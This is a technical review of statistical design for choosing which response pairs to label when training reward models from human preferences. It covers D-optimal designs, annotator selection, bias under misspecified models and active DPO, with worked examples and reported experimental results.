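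For language models, the model before preference training could supply the first guess. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) prove that a design computed from such a guess is nearly optimal if the guessed parameters lie within some fixed distance of the true ones. The theorem gives no guarantee when preference training has to move the model far. Their criterion targets the final language model instead of the determinant and leaves out the factor $p(1-p)$.

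### When is it safe to ignore the factor?

If no response in the pool beats its rival more than 70% of the time, no reward gap exceeds 0.85 and every weight $p(1-p)$ lies between 0.21 and 0.25. Equal weights would leave the best design unchanged, so the unweighted design's efficiency is at least the ratio of the smallest weight to the largest, which is 84%. It therefore needs at most 19% more labels to match the best design.

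The guarantee weakens quickly as the outcomes become more predictable. If some responses win 88% of the time, the bound rises to 2.4 times as many labels as the best design needs, and at 99% it rises to 25 times. The actual loss is often much smaller. In the three-response example, equal shares never need more than 50% more labels than the best design, however far apart the rewards are.

### Choosing the annotator as well as the pair

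Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that the unweighted designs of Mukherjee and colleagues and Scheid and colleagues are not guaranteed to be optimal for preference labels, because they omit $p(1-p)$. The objection is correct, but under the 88% cap on win probabilities that both papers' assumptions imply, the omission can make the designs worse by at most the factor of 2.4.

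Their sequential alternative, DualAL, restores the factor and also chooses the annotator. Each annotator has a skill parameter $\beta$ for each category of question, and the probability of preferring one response becomes a logistic function of $\beta\,\theta^\top z$. An annotator with $\beta = 0$ answers at random, and one with a large $\beta$ almost always picks the response with the higher reward. A label then contributes $\beta^2p(1-p)\,zz^\top$. At each step, DualAL refits the weights, computes the determinant that would result from each combination of pair and annotator, and requests a label from the combination with the largest determinant.

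Liu and colleagues prove that the most skilled annotator is not always the most informative. In the one-feature calculation, information now peaks where $\beta u$ is about 2.40, so for a pair with a reward gap of 3, an annotator with $\beta = 0.8$ provides about five times as much information as one with $\beta = 2$. The more skilled annotator would almost certainly choose the better response, which reveals very little about the size of the gap. The less reliable annotator's mistakes are useful because their frequency depends on that size. This works only if the mistakes follow the assumed logistic curve and the experimenter knows $\beta$.

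They tested DualAL in a simulation with five features and on the PRISM data. For PRISM, they used 3,072 features from the language model Gemma, sorted annotators into 14 groups and questions into 22 topics, and estimated the skill parameters from preference data before selection began. The budget was 5,000 labels. Each fitted reward model then picked one of two to four responses to each question, and the last two columns give the average human score of its picks. The simulation column gives the number of labels each method would need to match DualAL, calculated from the reported determinants.

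| Choice of pairs | Choice of annotators | Simulation: labels needed | PRISM score, batches of 50 | PRISM score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weighted D-optimal | weighted D-optimal | 1.0 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| random | weighted D-optimal | 3.4 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| weighted D-optimal | random | 1.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| unweighted D-optimal | random | 2.4 | 68.8 | 68.7 |
| APO | random | 2.2 | 66.2 | 66.1 |
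| random | random | 8.1 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Including $p(1-p)$ clearly helps in the simulation, where the model is true by construction. With random annotators, the unweighted design needs about 60% more labels than the weighted one. On PRISM, however, weighted selection of pairs with random annotators did worse than both the unweighted design and random labelling at both batch sizes. DualAL still came first, but its gains seem to depend on choosing annotators. It may be that 5,000 labels are too few to estimate 3,072 weights well enough for the estimated $p(1-p)$ to be useful, or that people's preferences are not linear in those features. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

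Even DualAL's simulation results are less impressive in absolute terms. After 1,000 labels, its estimate was on average a distance of 1.25 from the true weights. Estimating zero for every weight would have given an error of 1.12, the length of the true weight vector.

### What sequential selection does to the error bars

Any method that estimates $p(1-p)$ while collecting labels must use earlier labels to choose later comparisons. The information matrix then depends on the noise in those labels, so the fixed-design formula for the covariance no longer holds.

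Using earlier labels to decide which pair to label next can bias the estimated win rates. Suppose responses A and B are equally good, and a second annotator compares them only if A loses the first comparison. Half the time A wins its only comparison, a quarter of the time it wins one of two, and a quarter of the time it loses both. Its recorded win rate averages 62.5%, although its true rate is 50%. A weighted D-optimal rule can behave similarly, because an early win can make a pair look more decided than it is, which lowers its estimated $p(1-p)$ and leads the rule to choose another pair for the next label.

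The simplest remedy is to use the early labels only to choose pairs, then estimate the weights from new labels collected under the resulting fixed design. The ordinary formula is then valid again, but the estimate loses the information in the early labels.

Another is a confidence bound that holds however the pairs were chosen, but this bound is wider by a factor that grows with the number of features. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives a confidence interval for a fixed design. Once there are enough labels, the error in a given pair's predicted gap is at most a modest multiple of $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$, where $H$ is the weighted information matrix, and the multiple grows at most logarithmically with the number of features. The bound that Liu and colleagues prove for DualAL's sequentially chosen labels has an additional factor of about $\sqrt{d}$,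 where $d$ is the number of features. This factor is about 55 for the 3,072 features in their PRISM experiment.

They also prove that the effect of this dependence disappears as the number of labels grows. The estimate becomes normally distributed, with the same covariance as if the experimenter had known the true weights and used the ideal design. This result holds in the limit for a fixed number of features and a correct model, so it gives little assurance when there are fewer than two labels per feature.

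### Do efficient comparisons make people less consistent?

So far, annotators have been modeled as choosing at random, with logistic probabilities that differ between them. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't distinguish a person who wavers from a group that is divided. If 70% of people firmly prefer A and 30% firmly prefer B, then $p = 0.7$, and a D-optimal design treats the pair as a close and informative comparison. More labels would give a more precise estimate of an average that describes none of these people. In their survey, Liu and colleagues ask whether the target should be an average reward, one reward per subgroup or one per person, and D-optimality can't help with that choice.

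The design may also affect how people answer. Marketing and health researchers have studied this in choice experiments, where people choose between options described by a list of attributes. *Designing Discrete Choice Experiments* (Louviere, Islam and colleagues, 2008) reports 44 experiments on two product categories, which varied the number of attributes and how much the options differed on them. People answered less consistently when the design was more statistically efficient. This held regardless of the number of attributes and after allowing for differences in taste.

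Flynn, Bilger and colleagues (2016), in *Are Efficient Designs Used in Discrete Choice Experiments Too Difficult*, gave the same people both a more and a less efficient design on end-of-life care. In the more efficient one, most people did not trade one attribute against another. A third of those people did make trade-offs in the less efficient one. This is worse than extra noise, because someone who decides by a single attribute follows a different rule from the one the model assumes, and collecting more of their labels does not correct the estimate. Jonker and colleagues also list fatigue and people abandoning the survey as drawbacks.

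Bliemer, Rose and Beelaerts van Blokland come closest to a reply in *Experimental Design Influences on Stated Choice Outputs*. They asked 618 people to choose among plane tickets from Amsterdam to Barcelona. About a third saw an orthogonal design, which keeps the attributes uncorrelated and uses no guess at the weights. The others saw one of two Bayesian D-optimal designs based on a pilot with 36 people. Bliemer and colleagues found no difference in noise between the designs. For most of the weights, the orthogonal design needed 16% to 61% more respondents to reach statistical significance. The D-optimal designs did well even though the pilot's estimate of the weight on transfer time was only 40% of its final value.

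They point out that their result does not contradict Louviere and colleagues, because they kept the number of attributes and options constant. Even a small loss of consistency would matter, because information is proportional to $\beta^2$ for evenly matched pairs. Measured by the determinant, the better of the two efficient designs was equivalent to adding about 23% more respondents, and a 10% fall in $\beta$ would have cancelled that gain. Comparing two full answers is a different task from reading a table of ticket prices, so the size of the effect for AI feedback is uncertain. It would be easy to measure by showing some pairs twice and checking whether people repeat their choices less often on the pairs the design selected.

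The weights estimated from the air travel data also differed between designs. They imply that travellers would pay about €19 to avoid an hour of transfer time under the orthogonal design, and about €39 and €51 under the two efficient ones. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the confidence intervals for the weight on ticket price under the orthogonal design do not overlap with those under the efficient designs. Bliemer and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from questions in the orthogonal design where one ticket was clearly better than the rest. If the model were correct, the choice of questions would affect only the precision of the estimates in large samples.

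## What goes wrong when the reward is not linear in the features?

A reward model can misjudge a pair for two reasons. One is noise in the labels: a second batch on the same pairs would give slightly different weights. The other is that the features may be unable to express what people prefer, in which case the predicted gap stays wrong however many labels arrive. For a pair with feature difference $z$ and true reward gap $g$, the expected squared error splits accordingly:

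$$E\big[(\hat\theta^\top z - g)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta^\top z) + \big(E[\hat\theta^\top z] - g\big)^2.$$

The first term is the variance, which a D-optimal design keeps small. The second is the squared bias, which the determinant doesn't measure and which doesn't shrink as the number of labels $N$ grows.

### A perfect fit to the wrong curve

Suppose the short, medium and long responses are again coded $x = -1, 0, 1$, and the true reward is $x - 2x^2$. The rewards are then $-3$, $0$ and $-1$, so medium is best and short is worst. A developer who assumes that reward is linear in length would use the D-optimal design for a straight line, which uses every label to compare short with long. Long beats short by 2 units of reward and their codes differ by 2, so the estimated slope approaches 1. The fitted model scores long 1 above medium, but medium's true reward is 1 higher, so choosing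 the top-scored response loses one unit of reward.

More labels make this worse in one respect, because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value. With numerical labels and a noise variance of 1, the 95% confidence interval for long's lead over medium runs from 0.90 to 1.10 after 100 labels, and from 0.99 to 1.01 after 10,000. The true value, $-1$, is 40 standard errors from the estimate in the first case and 400 in the second.

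The developer would see no problem in the data, because the annotators have compared only short with long, and the line reproduces that gap exactly. The design also satisfies the Kiefer-Wolfowitz check on prediction variances exactly.

Fitting a more flexible model afterwards would not help either. If the developer adds $x^2$ as a second feature, every label has the feature difference $(2, 0)$, so every value of the curvature fits the labels equally well. A fitting method that penalises large weights will set the curvature to zero, which gives the straight line again. If a neural network is trained on these labels, its score for the medium response will come from its architecture and starting weights, because no annotator has judged that response.

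### The choice of pairs changes what the model learns

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what a Bradley-Terry fit converges to when the model is wrong. They prove that the expected training loss equals

$$C + Z\; E_{\text{compared pairs}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{true}} \,\|\, p_\theta\big)\Big],$$

where $C$ and $Z$ don't depend on the weights and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's win probability is from the true one. The average counts each pair as often as annotators compare it. In a realizable setting some $\theta$ makes every divergence zero, so these frequencies don't affect the answer in the limit. Otherwise the fit has to accept errors on some pairs to reduce them on others, and the pairs with the most labels count most.

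For a straight line fitted to the three responses, the limits are as follows.

| Shares (short–medium, medium–long, short–long) | Slope, numerical labels | Slope, win-or-lose labels | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | long |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.74 | long |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | long |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0 | −0.60 | −0.68 | short |

If 90% of the labels compare medium with long, the line slopes downwards and the model ranks the worst response first. A straight line cannot rank medium first under any design. The slope's dependence on the design may also be why the three designs in the air-ticket study by Bliemer and colleagues produced such different estimates of the price of an hour of transfer time.

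Pukdee and colleagues checked their result on two sets of simulated preferences that had the same best-fitting reward. One set followed the Bradley-Terry model, while the other could not be reproduced by any reward function. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the Bradley-Terry preferences. For the other set it fell only from 10.2 to 6.6, even though the learned reward was by then close to the best available.

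### The usual error bars no longer apply

The inverse of the information matrix is the covariance of the weights only if the model is right. Write $\theta_\xi$ for the weights that the fit converges to under a design $\xi$, and $e$ for the difference between a label and the prediction at $\theta_\xi$. In large samples the covariance of the estimate around $\theta_\xi$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, H^{-1} V H^{-1}, \qquad V = E\big[e^2 z z^\top\big],$$

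where $H$ is the information matrix per label. Statisticians call this the sandwich formula, because $V$ sits between two copies of $H^{-1}$. *A Note on Parameter Estimation for Misspecified Regression Models with Heteroskedastic Errors* (2015) describes its long history in work on misspecified models. If the model is right, $V$ is proportional to $H$ and the formula reduces to the familiar inverse. If it is wrong, $e$ contains the misfit as well as the noise.

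With numerical labels and equal shares of the three pairs, the fitted line predicts gaps of 1, 1 and 2. The true gaps are 3, $-1$ and 2, so the misfit is 2, $-2$ and 0. If the noise variance is 1 and the developer draws pairs at random in those proportions, the slope's variance is $0.5/N$ by the usual formula and $1.17/N$ by the sandwich formula, so the real standard error is about 1.5 times the reported one. The correction can also reduce the variance. With win-or-lose labels on the same pairs, the sandwich variance is a little over a tenth smaller than the usual one. A D-optimal design for a misspecified model therefore optimises a matrix that no longer gives the covariance of the estimates.

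Sandwich intervals, which remain valid in large samples when the Bradley-Terry assumption fails, are already used for preference data. Visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena vote between answers from two anonymous language models, and the site turns the votes into Bradley-Terry scores. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that the site reports sandwich intervals for these scores.

These intervals measure how much the estimate varies around $\theta_\xi$, which may itself be far from the truth. When every label compares short with long, the misfit on that pair is zero, so both formulas agree exactly, but the model is just as wrong about medium.

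### How much protection does the design still give?

A D-optimal design does offer some protection if the misfit is small everywhere. Suppose that for some weight vector the linear reward gap is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth on every pair in the pool, and let $\psi_i$ be the misfit on pair $i$. With numerical labels, the misfit shifts the predicted gap for a pair $z$ by

$$\Big|\sum_i \xi_i\, z^\top M^{-1} z_i\, \psi_i\Big| \;\le\; \varepsilon \sqrt{z^\top M^{-1} z} \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

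The first inequality follows from Cauchy-Schwarz, and the second from the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem, which caps the prediction variance at $d$. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) obtains a guarantee of the same order for problems where an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs, and treats the square root as a weakness of the method.

For a reward model with 4,096 features, $\sqrt d$ is 64. A misfit of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which would hardly matter by itself, could become an error of 6.4 in a predicted gap, and a gap of 3 already means one response wins 95% of the time. This is a worst case, and real misfit is unlikely to line up so badly with the design. But the bound doesn't improve with more labels, and a developer can't easily measure $\varepsilon$ for pairs that nobody has compared.

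### From Box and Draper to simulated preferences

In 1959, George Box and Norman Draper studied what happens when experimenters fit a polynomial but the truth is a polynomial of higher degree. Azriel (2021), in *Optimal minimax random designs for weighted least squares estimators*, quotes their main conclusion that when bias and variance matter equally, the best design is nearly the one that minimizes bias alone. For a straight line fitted on the interval from $-1$ to 1, the design with the least variance puts half the measurements at each end, whereas the design with the least bias spreads them evenly.

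Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, tested how much this matters when an algorithm chooses each measurement to be as informative as possible about the weights. For linear regression, their rule is the Bayesian version of D-optimality. The true curve was quadratic over inputs from 0 to 100, and the noise had a standard deviation of 100. They fitted a line, a quadratic and a cubic, each in 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 measurements, and scored each fit by the probability it assigned to 100 new observations at random inputs in that range.

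With the quadratic and cubic models, which can both represent the true function, the chosen measurements reduced the error faster than random ones, but the final error was the same. With the linear model, the chosen measurements led to a higher final error than random ones, and the difference was larger when the true function was further from any line.

Sloman and colleagues then ran an experiment closer to preference comparisons. Simulated people chose between a gamble and getting nothing, and the algorithm picked questions from a set of 200 gambles. The fitted model was a one-parameter form of expected utility theory. When the simulated people followed that theory, the chosen questions again beat random ones. When they followed cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains, the chosen questions gave systematically worse predictions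 than random ones. These results also come from 1,000 simulations of 100 questions. Random sampling also did better in a logistic version of the quadratic test.

They found that assuming more noise than there is reduces the harm. In the linear test, assuming a standard deviation of 1,000 instead of 100 removed the penalty. Almost none of the improvement came from better measurements, since the result was nearly the same when they kept the measurements chosen under the original assumption. The model mostly became less confident in its wrong predictions, and their score penalizes confident mistakes. This helps with forecasts but does little for a developer who only needs to know which response is best, because without a strong prior, least squares gives the same line whatever noise level the developer assumes.

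These are small models with one to four parameters, and Sloman and colleagues chose how each one is wrong. The models show that an informative design can do worse than random labelling even with win-or-lose labels, but they can't show how often that happens with a reward model that has thousands of features.

### Designs that limit the worst bias

One line of repairs keeps the linear model and changes the design. Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, defines the target as the best linear fit over all candidates, equally weighted, and allows the truth to depart from it by any function whose total squared size is below a limit. The design then minimises

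$$(1-\nu)\,\text{variance} + \nu\,\text{worst squared bias},$$

where $\nu$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the assumed misfit relative to the noise. At $\nu = 0$ the design ignores bias. At $\nu = 1$ it ignores noise and gives every candidate the same number of measurements.

For a straight-line model with 40 evenly spaced candidates, putting all measurements at the two ends instead of spreading them equally cuts the total prediction variance by about a third, from 80 to 54 on a relative scale. It also raises the worst squared bias from 1 to 20.

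Wiens's new result is that these compromise designs also solve the more natural problem of minimising the variance while keeping the worst bias below a chosen cap. Experimenters can name a tolerable bias instead of picking $\nu$ directly. But the cap is relative to the size of the misfit, so they still have to guess how wrong the linear model might be. The right compromise also depends on the budget. More labels average out the noise but not the misfit, so for any fixed misfit the best design moves towards equal shares as $N$ grows.

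Pesce and Riccomagno (2018), in *Large Datasets, Bias and Model Oriented Optimal Design of Experiments*, review a version of this criterion for the determinant. They also review a method for experimenters who know the form and size of the missing terms, which maximises the determinant subject to a limit on the bias those terms cause in the main weights. They find that current methods suit datasets with many observations and few features, which is not the case for a reward model.

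Neither approach rescues the three-response example. Suppose the developer knows that the missing term is exactly $-2x^2$. With numerical labels, it shifts the estimated slope by

$$\frac{2(\xi_1 - \xi_2)}{\xi_1 + \xi_2 + 4\xi_3},$$

where the shares are in the same order as in the table. The shift is zero when every label compares short with long, so that design has no bias in the slope and the most information about it. Wiens describes a similar case with measurements at $-1$, 0 and 1 and a line through the origin. All symmetric designs have the same worst bias there, so even the robust criterion puts everything at the two ends. These designs protect the best straight line. In the example, the best straight line ranks the wrong response first.

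### Weighting the labels back

Azriel disputes Box and Draper's conclusion, arguing that bias dominated in their analysis because ordinary least squares converges to the best line for the chosen points rather than for the whole range. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each label's loss by the ratio of the pair's frequency in the target population to its frequency in the design. The fit then converges to the same model weights that random labelling would give.

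To weight the labels, the developer needs to know the probability with which the method selects each pair, but not how the model is wrong. Every pair must have some chance of selection, however. A D-optimal design often gives most pairs no chance, and weighting can't replace labels that were never collected. Azriel adds that the selection has to be random. If the measurement points are fixed in advance, the true curve can depart from the line at exactly those points, which makes the worst-case error unlimited.

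The weights also remove most of the design's advantage. With numerical labels, comparing only short with long needs half as many labels as random labelling. If the weights are used to fit the best line for all three pairs equally, the best design gives half the labels to the short–long pair and a quarter to each of the others, and the saving falls from a half to a ninth. Badly chosen shares can make the design worse than random labelling. If 80% of the labels follow the short–long design and the rest are random, the weighted estimate needs nearly twice as many labels as plain random labelling.

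Chatbot Arena reweights its votes in this way so that all pairs of models count equally toward the scores. A simulation based on the site's fitted scores gave a similar result. Random selection needed 54% more votes than adaptive selection to estimate the win rates between models to a set precision, but only 5% more to estimate the Bradley-Terry scores. The adaptive rule was designed to improve the win-rate estimates, which may explain part of the difference.

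Azriel derives the design that suits the weighted estimate when the misfit has a known limit relative to the noise. For a straight line, this design spreads measurements over the whole range, placing them two to four times as densely at the ends as in the middle. When the noise is low, each point's selection probability is proportional to its leverage, which is the prediction variance it would have if the experimenter measured every candidate once. Shimizu, Cheng and colleagues prove in *Improved Active Learning via Dependent Leverage Score Sampling* (2023) that sampling by leverage can learn a linear function of $d$ features from about $d\log d$ numerical labels, even if an adversary controls the errors. In their tests, spreading out the selected points reduced the number of labels by up to half compared with drawing them independently. Leverage sampling does not require an estimate of the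 size of the misfit, but it can still only approximate the best linear fit.

The case for weighting is weaker for neural networks. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, developed weights for a finite pool in which each item is labelled at most once. The weights clearly improved linear regression. For an image classifier with about 80,000 parameters, they removed the bias in the estimated loss as intended, but the trained networks did about as well as before or slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues explain this by a second bias. A flexible network overfits, which makes its training loss too low, while actively chosen items are unusually hard, which raises the loss. The two biases partly cancel, and the weights remove only the one from active selection. The same could happen with reward models, which are also large networks trained on relatively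 few labels, although image classification is a different task.

### Rules that judge the misfit as they go

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) proposes a selection rule designed to protect against model error. The rule multiplies the usual information gain by two factors, one favouring measurements that resemble the test population and the other favouring measurements where learning more should offset the model's error instead of adding to it. In three simulated problems with misspecified models, one of them a line fitted to a quadratic, the full rule predicted better than both random sampling and the standard informative design. In the other two problems, locating a signal's source and modelling drug levels in blood, it also chose the least representative measurements of any method, so resemblance to the test population can't fully explain its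 better predictions.

The second factor requires an estimate of the best model in the class. Tang and colleagues get this estimate by training a second model to fit the data while disagreeing with the first. Their theory sets the required disagreement from the size of the worst misfit. Since that size is unknown, it has to be tuned, and they leave automatic tuning to future work.

Other Bayesian proposals also change how the model learns from each answer. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that experimenters rely on the model both to choose experiments and to interpret the results, and uses a form of Bayesian updating that is less sensitive to errors in the model for both steps. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) criticises earlier robust methods as ad hoc and chooses the experiment that does best in the worst case. Defining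 the worst case requires a limit on how far the truth may lie from the model, which the developer again has to supply.

### Mixing in random pairs

The simplest fix is to use part of the labelling budget on randomly chosen pairs. In the three-response example, suppose a share of the labels goes to random pairs and the rest to short–long. The table gives the information per label about the slope and the curvature. The last column gives the number of labels needed for the true lead of medium over long to equal two standard errors, assuming numerical labels with a noise variance of 1 and a model that includes $x^2$.

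| Random share | Slope information | Curvature information | Labels needed for equal slope precision | Labels to separate medium from long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 0 | 1.00 times | never |
| 10% | 3.8 | 0.067 | 1.05 times | about 61 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 0.133 | 1.11 times | about 31 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 0.333 | 1.33 times | about 13 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 0.667 | 2.00 times | about 8 |

If the reward is linear in length, choosing 20% of the comparisons at random requires 11% more labels for the same precision. If it is not linear, about 31 labels from this mixture are enough to find that medium beats long, which comparing only short and long responses could never show. Labels that record only which response won carry less information, so the same mixture needs about 250 of them.

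Mixing in random draws also limits how badly the design can misrepresent the pool. Tang and colleagues extend an earlier bound that multiplies the squared misfit by the largest ratio of a candidate's frequency in the test population to its frequency among the labels. That ratio is infinite for the pure short–long design, but at most 5 if a fifth of the labels are random draws from the population.

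This repair doesn't require the developer to guess the form or size of the error, but the developer does have to act on what the random labels show. A straight line fitted to numerical labels from the 80–20 mixture still has a slope of exactly 1 and still ranks long first. The random labels are useful for testing that line, which predicts that annotators will choose long over medium 73% of the time, when they will actually do so only 27% of the time. Sloman and colleagues likewise recommend testing for misspecification and adding exploratory measurements.

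Random pairs will still tend to miss rare errors, as in Das and colleagues' example of the one odd prompt. After a test fails, someone still has to find features that can express the curve, whether by adding $x^2$ by hand or by taking features from a trained network.

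## Can the last layer of a network stand in for known features?

The final layer of a neural reward model is linear, so developers can treat its inputs, the last-layer features, as the known features that D-optimal design requires. This is the most common way to apply the method to neural networks, and it is sound as long as the layers below stay fixed. Training usually changes those layers, and the guarantee then applies only to the model as it was before the change.

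### Select, label, retrain

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, set out the procedure and tested it on language-model data. The version they presented at the ICML conference has the title *Active Reward Modeling*. Each round has six steps:

1. Draw some prompts and pair up responses to them, which gives a candidate pool.
2. Run each response through the current network, record its last-layer features, and subtract to get the feature difference $z$ for every pair.
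3. Estimate each pair's win probability $\hat p$ from the current scores.
4. Choose the batch that maximises $\det \sum \hat p(1-\hat p)\, z z^\top$.
5. Ask annotators to label the batch, and add it to the earlier labels.
6. Retrain the whole network on all the labels, then start again.

With 20,000 candidate pairs, there are far too many possible batches to compare in step 4, so Shen and colleagues use a shortcut. They start from the determinant for the whole pool and calculate how quickly it would fall if one pair counted slightly less. The rate for each pair is proportional to

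$$\hat p(1-\hat p)\, z^\top M^{-1} z,$$

where $M$ is the information matrix of the whole pool. This is the pair's leverage, adjusted for binary labels. The batch consists of the pairs with the highest values.

Like the practical version of APO, the shortcut scores every pair only once, so it can choose a redundant batch. Suppose the two responses differ only in one feature in 100 pairs and only in a second feature in three other pairs, all by the same amount and with equal weights. Each of the 100 pairs has leverage 1/100, and each of the three has leverage 1/3. A batch of three would therefore contain only the pairs that differ in the second feature and give no information about the first. Shen and colleagues also describe a version that draws pairs at random in proportion to their leverage. In this example, each draw would be equally likely to come from either group, which matches the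 equal split between the groups in the exact D-optimal design.

### What retraining does to the design

If the layers below the last one stayed fixed, the earlier bound of about $d/\sqrt{N}$ would hold for any reward linear in the last-layer features, where $d$ is the width of the last layer.

Step 6 replaces the features. An invertible linear change leaves the D-optimal design the same, but after a change that no linear map can reproduce, the batch that maximised the old determinant may not come close to maximising the new one.

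Suppose a network has a single last-layer feature, with values $-1$, 0 and 1 for the short, medium and long responses. With numerical labels, the D-optimal design compares only short with long. The table shows how efficient those labels are after retraining changes the feature.

| New feature values (short, medium, long) | Best pair to label now | Efficiency of the old labels | Labels needed, relative to the best design |
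|---|---|---|---|
| −2, 0, 2 | short–long | 100% | 1 |
| −3, 0, −1 | short–medium | 44% | 2.25 times |
| 0, 1, 0 | short–medium or medium–long | 0% | no number is enough |

In the second row, the feature now equals the true reward from the earlier curved-reward example, so the network has improved, but its old labels have lost more than half their value. The network might never learn this feature, because annotators have not judged the medium response. The labels therefore provide little signal for changing that response's feature value, and the next round is likely to compare short with long again.

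Recomputing the features after every round would not solve everything. The last-layer formula measures uncertainty about the weights $\theta$ and treats the features as exact. When training changes the weights by $\delta\theta$ and a pair's feature difference by $\delta z$, the predicted gap changes by approximately

$$z^\top \delta\theta + \theta^\top \delta z,$$

and the formula covers only the first term. If a network gives two responses identical features, then $z = 0$ and the calculated variance is zero. The design will not select that pair, even if the features match only because the network has not yet learned to tell the two responses apart. Gradient features, which describe the whole network, are an attempt to include the second term.

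### Results with frozen embeddings

Shen and colleagues avoided most of this movement by freezing the language model. They ran each prompt and response through it once and saved the embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. They then trained a small network with three hidden layers of 64 units on these embeddings. Only the small network changed between rounds, and the design used just the 64 features from its last hidden layer.

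The prompts came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, and three language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA3 8B, generated the responses. Existing reward models served as simulated annotators. Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules with five random seeds each. The rules included the weighted determinant (with and without the information from earlier labels), the unweighted determinant, choosing the pairs closest to a tie, choosing those with the largest predicted gap, and BatchBALD, a Bayesian method. For each test prompt, the researchers measured how well the reward model ranked 500 responses and how good its top choice was.

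The two weighted D-optimal rules did best on both measures and varied less between runs than the others. Doubling the hidden units or the prompts per round made little difference.

Batch sizes ranged from 125 to 1,000. Smaller batches helped the D-optimal rules but had no clear effect on the others. Outdated features could explain this, because a batch of 1,000 uses the same features for eight times as many labels as a batch of 125. But small batches also keep $\hat p$ up to date and limit the redundancy that ranking by leverage allows, and the experiment does not separate these effects from that of outdated features.

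Frequent retraining is practical here because the network is small. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that training and evaluating a similar network on 10,000 comparisons took 28 seconds without a GPU. The same job took 79 minutes on a GPU for Gemma 2B, even when training only a small number of added parameters. If the time is proportional to the number of labels, retraining after every 125 labels up to 10,000 would take about 19 minutes for the small network and more than two days for Gemma.

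In another test, the simulated annotators compared responses to different prompts. Every selection rule became more efficient, and D-optimal selection again did best. Simulated annotators score all responses on one scale, so they can compare any two. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach assumes such a scale exists, but people may not have one for comparing a poem with a tax calculation.

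### A prior learned from the data

Shen and colleagues explain the method's stability in Bayesian terms. If the last-layer weights have a normal prior with variance $\tau^2$, the rewards of responses A and B have covariance $\tau^2 f(A)^\top f(B)$ before any labels arrive, so the features determine which responses the model expects to have similar rewards. Training the lower layers amounts to choosing this prior from the data, which statisticians call empirical Bayes. With this prior, maximising the determinant minimises the remaining uncertainty about the weights, measured by the entropy of a normal approximation. BatchBALD needs a prior for the entire network, which Shen and colleagues suggest may make it less robust.

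Empirical Bayes treats the fitted prior as certain, which is reasonable if the data determine it well. But with embeddings of 2,048 numbers, the lower layers have about 139,000 parameters, many times the number of labels. Many settings of those layers could fit the labels about equally well while producing different features. The empirical Bayes argument explains why the method is simple and stable, but it doesn't show that the calculated uncertainty is accurate.

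In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared two ways of tracking uncertainty in small reward models for simulated robots and mazes, using 60 comparisons per task. One method tracked uncertainty in the last layer only. Their own method tracked it along 200 directions in the parameters of the whole network, which they found by recording how the weights moved during initial training. Across 12 tasks, their method predicted unseen preferences at least as well as the last-layer method and ran more than 40 times faster. They chose comparisons by expected information gain, so they did not test the determinant. They also say it is unclear whether the approach would work at the scale of large language models.

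### The same approximation in DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Let $\pi(A)$ be the probability that the model produces response A to a given prompt, and $\pi_0(A)$ the probability before preference training. DPO sets the log-odds that A beats B to

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\right],$$

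where $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point.

*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this linear by assuming that $\pi(A)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta^\top f(A)}$, where $f(A)$ holds the last-layer features of the prompt and response together. The constant of proportionality cancels, so $\log(\pi(A)/\pi(B)) = \theta^\top z$. The term with $\pi_0$ is known, so the problem becomes logistic regression with the information matrix $\beta^2\sum p(1-p)\,zz^\top$. The paper's algorithm, ADPO, repeatedly requests a label for the pair that would most increase the determinant of this matrix, using the current estimate of $p$. A variant, ADPO+, selects from comparisons that already have labels and uses all of those labels to estimate $p$, so it saves training time but not annotation.

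Kveton and colleagues prove that the largest error in the log-odds over the pool is at most of order $d/\sqrt n$ after $n$ labels, ignoring logarithms. Unlike earlier proofs, theirs allows each pair only one label. They must therefore assume that the pool is diverse enough that, at every step, some unlabelled pair is at least $1/\kappa$ times as uncertain as the most uncertain pair in the whole pool, for a fixed $\kappa$. This assumption fails if some feature varies in only one pair. Once that pair has been labelled, its variance stops falling while the variance of the others continues to fall, so $\kappa$ has to grow with the budget and the bound no longer shrinks. They give no upper limit for $\kappa$.

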